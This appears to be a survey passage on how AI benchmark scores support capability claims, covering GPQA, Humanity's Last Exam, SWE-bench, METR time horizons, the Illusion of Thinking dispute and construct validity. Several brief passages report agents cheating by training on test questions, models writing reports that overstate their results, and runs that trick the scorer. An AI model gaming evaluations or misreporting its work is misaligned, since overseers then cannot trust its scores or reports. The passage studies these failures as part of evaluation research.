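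*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper that uses GPQA, reports that the specialists got 65% of the questions right, or 74% after discounting clear errors they spotted in retrospect. The outsiders got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, despite spending over 30 minutes per question on average. The gap between the two groups is the main evidence that GPQA tests specialist knowledge, because if both had scored 34%, the questions might just have been bad.

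Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists who checked them answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The questions were selected using people's answers, so the filter does not penalise any particular model. However, choosing questions that these specialists got right raises their score on the subset, so a fair human baseline needs new specialists. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. At that level, the standard error on 198 questions is almost two points, which is more than the usual gap between leading models.

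### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, set out to make the last broad academic test with definite answers that models would need. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the work. The test, HLE for short, has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, and the organisers built it in four steps:

1. Nearly 1,000 specialists submitted questions, each with a short, checkable answer and a detailed solution. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship for any accepted question.
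2. Several leading models tried each question. It went forward if they could not solve it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees rated these questions and suggested improvements.
4. Organisers and trained reviewers approved the final set. They kept some questions private, to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

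One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. For the rest, the model must give an exact answer, and another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, judges whether it matches the official one. The score is the share of matches.

In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on just the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design", since step 2 removed questions that the models of the time could answer. Those models scored above zero mainly because their answers vary from one run to the next. A model that gets a question right in three runs out of ten has a 70% chance of failing it during that step, and may then get it right on the finished test. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading small gains near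 zero as progress.

The filter also affects their second measure, calibration. They asked each model to state its confidence in every answer and calculated

$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(c_b - a_b)^2}$$

where each $b$ is a group of answers with similar stated confidence, $n_b$ is the number of answers in it, $n$ the total, $c_b$ the average confidence and $a_b$ the accuracy. A model that claims 90% confidence throughout and gets 8% right has an error of 82 points, and o1's was 83. But suppose a model is 90% confident in 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, yet on the 100 failures alone its error is 90 points. For the models that took part in the filtering, HLE's figures therefore exaggerate overconfidence.

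In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% on HLE for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools, while o1 had to answer without them. HLE's questions and answers are online, where a model with web access could find them unless the tester blocks the pages. The rise from 8% to 74.2% is far too large to come from noise, but it reflects both better models and more favorable test conditions. HLE's questions were also filtered against the models of 2024, and that filter was bound to be less effective against later models.

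Phan and colleagues had said in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

### Wrong answers in the key

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI systems for science, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions against published research. It estimated that peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it may not be a gas. HLE's organisers ran their own review of such questions and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers.

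Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong official answers, as in Shirali and colleagues' analysis of dynamic benchmarks. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer and the models can solve 80% of the others, the filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It keeps all 50 faulty questions because a correct answer to them counts as a failure. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the test.

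The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. That score and Fable 5.2's 74.2% come from different models and different questions, so they do not show which version is harder.

Physics tests have similar faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six of them and found problems in every one, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. On the corrected questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of each set at least once in four attempts. This measure, called pass@4, is generous, because a model that is right half the time on every question would reach 94%. The paper recommends the average over the four attempts as a better guide to reliability, and cautions that scores before and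 after the repairs are not strictly comparable because the repairs involved expert judgement. In many cases, though, the model had solved the problem correctly and the official solution was wrong, so the experts were not simply deleting the model's failures.

### Repairing real software

SWE-bench, also from 2023, grades a model by running tests on the code it writes instead of comparing its answers with an answer key. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before a human fixed it, and has to change the code. Software then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass, while the rest passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

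Some of the tests were unfair, so OpenAI paid software engineers to look for them. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company wanted better evidence of how well models can act on their own, because software engineering ability was a key part of one of the risk levels in its safety framework. Scores for repairing Python projects therefore helped inform OpenAI's judgements about dangerous autonomy.

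Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that the remaining failures often were not the model's fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

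| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct repair need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the report does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A model can repair the program correctly and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

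The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the description for some problems. For now, OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

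The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI picked, and amounts to 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, no honest score could exceed about 84%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later reached 93.9%, so it passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have recalled the original repairs or guessed the hidden requirements from each project's conventions, and the score would be the same in either case.

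Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported the 93.9% and still called the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding skill, noting that most people Clark meets at leading labs now write code entirely through AI. Their reliance on AI is good evidence that models have become useful programmers, but it does not show that a gain from 81% to 94% on this test measures how much more useful they are. The research group Epoch AI marks the test as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

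Passing all the tests doesn't make a repair acceptable, either. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed, citing poor code quality and broken conventions. The tests check what a program does, but maintainers also have to read and extend the code for years. If they rejected the same share of passing changes from a model that scores 80%, they would accept its work on about 40% of the problems. Maintainers reject some human work too, so part of that loss reflects their standards rather than a weakness specific to AI.

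### Measuring difficulty in human time

A percentage on SWE-bench is hard to compare with one on HLE. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model works.

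METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or estimates the time if it has no reliable attempts. It gives the model tools and a program that lets it act step by step, adjusts this setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model about six times on each remaining task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scorer instead of doing the task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, in 80 groups of similar tasks.

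For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $p(t)$ the predicted chance that the model succeeds, $h$ the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 0.6. For an 80% chance, the exponent has to equal $-\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about $-1.39$. The task must therefore be $1.39/0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. The same curve gives:

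| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

A "one-hour" model in this example is reliable only on tasks of a few seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result.

The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows what kind of task they have can predict success much more accurately than by using the curve.

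### How exact the hours are

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The first two figures below come from METR's original task suite, and the others from a larger suite it adopted in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects most of the later figures.

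| Model | METR published its result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says it is so wide because METR had few very long tasks, had often estimated rather than measured how long they take humans, and the best models now passed nearly all of its tasks. When a model rarely fails, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies beyond most of the data. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still thought the result showed faster progress than expected.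 In January Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and a month later the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that.

METR says measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

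Longer tasks do not solve every problem with the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A constant doubling time need not mean constant progress, and an extrapolation in hours assumes that the relation between length and difficulty holds for tasks nobody has tried yet.

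The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times, but the horizons changed more. Averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and accounting for failed ones raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 12 hours into about 5 or 28. The trend would not change unless METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check from the published data.

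### What a finished task is evidence of

A completed six-hour task is better evidence that a model can carry out work than a correct exam answer. To finish the task, the model has to choose its own steps, use tools and recover from its mistakes, and an exam question requires little of this. The result is also easier to interpret. A time horizon supports a statement such as "this model completes about half of self-contained software tasks that take an expert six hours", whereas a score of 60% on HLE doesn't translate directly into work. Contamination remains possible, but METR keeps many of its tasks private.

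METR's time horizons need several qualifications. Its experts started without knowledge of the project, so its two-hour tasks resemble two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who knows the code. Nearly all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, with less robust data. Horizons grew similarly across these fields but differed greatly in length, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The original tasks also have clear goals that software can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests on it.

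Many readers drop these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. Naam estimates that the best model of September 2026 has a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matched the estimates to the models the companies had used, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

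Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from an index that combines many benchmarks, not from a METR measurement, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some also comes from the kind of work the agents were given. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours. On the curve in the example above, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes implies a success rate of about 30% on three-hour tasks. The agents did better than that on long tasks, so their low 80% horizon suggests that they also fail many short ones. Missing background or an impossible request can make a task of any length fail, and METR designs its tasks to avoid both. Even so, the 26.7-hour figure would badly mislead a manager deciding what research to delegate.

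### Work without a ready-made answer

Training a model well is more open-ended than repairing a bug, because it can be done in many ways and has no single correct result. *ImportAI 449* reports a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve other models by training them further, with software scoring the results. Before this training, the models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average to 23.2%, which was 36% of the gain achieved by the human teams that had developed the models, who reached 51.1%. Some months earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 9.9%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, which would earn them a higher score if nobody inspected the runs.

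Agents on that benchmark can follow known methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a new one. Researchers had recently invented a better training method, and two models that had never seen it tried to devise one as good, using thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved over 90% of the corrected physics problems within four attempts, but those problems were known to have solutions, and their statements contained what was needed to find them. Inventing a method requires deciding which ideas deserve an experiment and recognising when one has failed.

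Two newer models came closer to the human gain but did not match it. They already knew of the method, so their results reflect both research skill and recall, and Epoch AI would need another unpublished invention to separate the two. The study shows that these models failed at this one invention under these conditions, which gives little basis for estimating a general rate of success at research.

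METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. Such training is harder to apply when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to confirm.

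Epoch AI also tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's own combined index of benchmark scores. A draft that falls short of that standard may still save an employee hours of work, but a pass mark set at the level of a finished product does not measure that saving.

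## When a score supports a capability claim, 2024 to 2026

After reporting that a model got 95% of a test right, people usually go on to claim that it can or can't reason, which covers tasks that nobody has scored. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin point out that researchers, companies and governments all talk about what models can do without explaining what having a capability means. They propose that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

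### What it means for a model to "try"

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin think most researchers work with a simple definition of capability: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. They explain the reasons for this definition by asking whether a person called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so Kevin has to get many vases right. He might also fail in a dark room without having lost the ability. For a language model, the equivalents of the lighting are the prompt, the tools and the other test conditions.

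That definition counts some successes that it shouldn't. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be picking out the worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by adding a condition:

$$\text{Can}(M, X) \iff \text{for some } B,\ \text{reliably across items } q:\ T_B(q) \rightarrow S_B(q)$$

$M$ is the model and $B$ is a set of test conditions. $T_B(q)$ means that the model's output on item $q$ is best explained as directed at doing X, and $S_B(q)$ means that the output succeeds. "Trying" is shorthand for $T$ and does not imply that models have intentions.

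To test whether a model is trying to do a task, an evaluator checks that its output changes when part of the input that matters to the task is altered, and stays the same when only irrelevant parts are. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it stays 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model isn't adding. A model whose answers are always one too low passes both checks, so by this definition it is trying to add, even though it fails.

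Earlier tests had already used both changes that alter the right answer, as in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, and changes that preserve it, as in CheckList's invariance tests. Harding and Sharadin turn the idea into a general procedure. Evaluators run many items under several sets of conditions, discard outputs that fail a preselected test of whether the model was trying, and count successes among the rest. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

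Discarding outputs can make a model look better than it is. If a model tries on only 100 of 1,000 items and gets 90 right, its success rate when it tries is 90%, but the evidence covers only a tenth of the test. Harding and Sharadin accept that such results deserve less trust. Evaluators should at least report how often the model tried.

A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. Developers train chatbots on human ratings to turn down harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, not how well it does when it tries. That would explain why unusual prompts or a little retraining can bring the behaviour back.

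Harding and Sharadin discuss several difficulties with their account:

- Input changes can't separate two processes that give the same outputs under all conditions, which matters to anyone asking whether a model "really" understands.
- In translation, almost any change to the input changes the right output, so the second check has nothing to work with.
- It is often unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before a memorised answer stops being useful.
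- If training stopped a model from ever trying to produce hate speech, the definition might still credit it with the ability, although most people would say it had lost it.

For the last case, they suggest also requiring that the model be at all likely to do something that would lead to success. For the others, researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

The phrase "some set of conditions" is also a problem because a prompt can contain anything from a bare question to the complete answer. The check for trying excludes prompts that let a model copy the answer, but it doesn't limit hints. A model that succeeds only with a detailed method in its prompt has a weaker ability than one that needs no help, so a capability claim is clearer if it states how much help the model had.

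### Why successes and failures need different checks

By this definition, a model "can" do a task if it succeeds under some conditions and "cannot" only if it succeeds under none. A low score may therefore reflect poor elicitation, as with OPT on HellaSwag in the wrong format, while a high score may come from a cue in the test, as with BERT on the argument test.

An invented example shows how much each problem matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. The prompt is poor, so a model with the ability passes the test only 60% of the time. The test also contains a cue, so a model without the ability passes 30% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has the ability:

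$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.67$$

Better elicitation might raise the 60% to 95%, and removing the cue might lower the 30% to 5%:

| Test | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt, cue present | 67% | 36% |
| Better prompt, cue present | 76% | 7% |
| Poor prompt, cue removed | 92% | 30% |
| Better prompt, cue removed | 95% | 5% |

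Better elicitation mostly makes failures more informative, so anyone who reports that a model can't do something should describe how hard they tried to get it to succeed. Reports of success should explain how the evaluators ruled out shortcuts, because removing cues mostly makes successes more informative.

Harding and Sharadin also favour comparing models by giving each the prompt that suits it best. In HELM, Liang and colleagues had used the same prompts for every model, reasoning that choosing prompts is part of what users do. Identical prompts show what a user gets without adapting to the model, whereas tailored prompts come closer to showing what the model can do.

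### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a striking failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of working before they answer. To avoid contaminated mathematics tests and control the difficulty, they used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

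| Puzzle | Task |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a row with one empty space |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there |
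| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern |

The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves for Tower of Hanoi and $(n+1)^2 - 1$ for Checker Jumping. The model had to list every move, and software checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles of increasing size to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well under their output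 limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which attributes the collapse to the design of the experiments. By Lawsen's account, the AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the comment.

One objection is that the longest solutions exceed the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and fits, but a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 and doesn't. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models end their answers early even when they have room to continue, citing an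 output that included a statement about stopping to avoid making the answer too long. However, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first failed move with eight disks came at around move 40, whereas an answer that merely ended early should have been correct up to the point where it stopped.

As with exact-match scores, small errors add up over a long solution and can look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 73% chance of solving five disks, an 8% chance of solving eight and almost no chance of solving ten. However, a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in any long puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. R1 also collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues turned off the random sampling of its words. Accumulated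 errors therefore probably explain only part of the collapse.

Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing results is much stronger. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted those cases as failures. They now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and maintain that their conclusion holds because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

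Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. The two sides were testing different abilities, because a model can know a method, or write a program that applies it, and still make mistakes when it carries out hundreds of steps itself. The program would be enough for a company that needs the puzzle solved, but the Apple team wanted to know whether the model could follow the steps.

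Two later experiments had the model write less text at once. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the resulting position. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks and often looping through legal moves. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make one move at a time and see the new position. This did not delay the collapse either, so long answers were evidently not the main cause.

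The results for River Crossing were different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, which Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, puzzles that leave few safe moves. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original failures did not extend to every reasoning model of 2025.

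*LEAD* (2026) describes a set-up that helps identify why a model fails at Tower of Hanoi. It gives the model the best strategy and makes it write both the move and the resulting position at each step. Researchers can then tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks. Losing track would be a failure of bookkeeping more than of planning.

The experiments support the limited claim that several reasoning models from 2025 could not reliably carry out a Tower of Hanoi solution of a few hundred moves without writing a program. They don't support a claim about reasoning in general or about later models. Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

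Even when many different models fail, the test may be the cause. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, teams submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best score on any outcome was 0.23. The models were varied, but the data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features each. Later interviews with 40 families revealed causes the survey had missed. For example, one child who did better at school than predicted had strong support from people outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor, not that such outcomes are unpredictable.

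### From a mathematics score to "can reason"

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion. To check the assumptions in such an argument, they adopt a four-step procedure from educational testing:

1. Define the conclusion.
2. State the conditions under which it would follow from the score.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
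4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

They apply it to ImageNet and the Fragile Families Challenge, but it works equally well for a model that scores 95% on GSM8K, a test of school math problems.

Suppose the conclusion is that the model can reason. This could mean that it solves word problems, or that it draws correct conclusions from given facts in any subject. Most people would understand the broader meaning, so the argument has to reach that far. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, it has four parts:

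| Inference | Condition | Evidence from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| From the test items to new items of the same kind | The holdout conditions | Leading models of 2024 did about as well on the newly written GSM1k |
| From this test to other tests of the task | Scores hold up with other problems and scoring rules | New names and numbers made little difference to GPT-4o, but some smaller models did worse |
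| From the tests to the task described in words | The problems cover the main parts of the task, and the scoring rule rewards success at it | All the problems use basic arithmetic, and the scorer checks only the final answer |
| From the task to a hidden ability | A theory explains the ability and its relation to others, and the test samples what the theory describes | The test comes with no such theory |

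The evidence is weaker further down the table. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note that GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and that the problems also require arithmetic. A wrong answer can come from a failure in any of these skills, such as Phi-2's calculation errors. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, and letting models submit a mathematical expression for software to evaluate.

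A scoring rule can also give credit for odd answers. ImageNet's contest allowed five guesses per picture, so a model could label a miniature schnauzer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get full marks.

After the fourth step, the mathematics score supports the narrower conclusion that the model solves about 95% of new word problems of this type and difficulty. Bean and colleagues likewise consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want people to be clearer when they extend the result to logical reasoning. A broader claim would need good results on other kinds of reasoning, such as legal cases or planning problems, and an explanation of why these should be grouped together.

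### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what it takes to show that a test measures something like reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

| Account | What makes a test of reasoning valid | Main difficulty for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl, 1955 | Scores relate to other scores as a theory of reasoning predicts | The available theories describe people |
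| Messick, 1989, later refined by Kane | Evidence supports the particular interpretation and use of the scores | It gives little help in saying what reasoning is |
| Borsboom and colleagues, 2004 | Reasoning exists in the test-taker, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Researchers would have to find it inside the model |

Borsboom's account is the most demanding. Researchers studying models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition. Freiesleben thinks this is far from finding a mechanism for reasoning, and that it would be too strict to give up all talk of capabilities until someone finds one, because such talk helps people describe and predict what models do.

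Messick and Kane avoid the question of what exists inside the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka's four steps follow Kane. In the 2026 paper, Freiesleben argues that this approach works well once people agree on what they are measuring, as in weather forecasting, but that nobody has settled what "reasoning" means for a language model. Critics also complain that Messick defines validity too broadly, because he includes the ethical and practical consequences of using a test.

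Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, which defines a construct by its predicted relations to tasks and other constructs, together called a nomological network. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning combines narrower tasks such as continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Reasoning should also correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

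Researchers would draw up this network before writing any questions. They would then build a test for each task and check that it agrees with an independent test of the same task. They would combine the task scores into a reasoning score, run many models on all the tests, and compare the observed correlations with the predicted ones. If reasoning scores were unrelated to working memory, either the tests or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

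Borsboom objects that correlations are not enough, however large, and that few psychological terms can be defined by their relations to other terms. Freiesleben replies that if an ability does cause test scores, the correlations should appear, so checking for them is at least necessary. Rich networks of correlations are also more practical to build for models than for people, since a model can take hundreds of tests.

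The human theory may not fit language models, as Freiesleben acknowledges. Models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, especially after equal practice, because larger and better-trained models do better on most things. A positive correlation between reasoning and memory is therefore easy to find and is weak evidence for the theory. A prediction that two abilities are unrelated would be a much harder test. Factor models, which explain many scores by a few underlying abilities, are one way to examine such patterns.

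The accounts can also be combined. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs typically need support from a nomological network, and Freiesleben and Zezulka require a theory for claims about hidden abilities. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, starts from the claim that an evaluator wants to make. According to Freiesleben, the paper uses nomological networks within an approach like Kane's to handle complex constructs. For a simple claim, such as accuracy on tax forms, the evaluator can leave the network out.

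### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Bean and colleagues examined how often the makers of benchmarks provide such arguments. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. Some of the results:

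| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark should measure | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some items because they were readily available | 39.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

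Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned something whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper.

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design came closer to what users want. The reviewers also made judgement calls. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages describe what researchers did and reported, so a benchmark without a stated justification may still be good. The sample excludes tests that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

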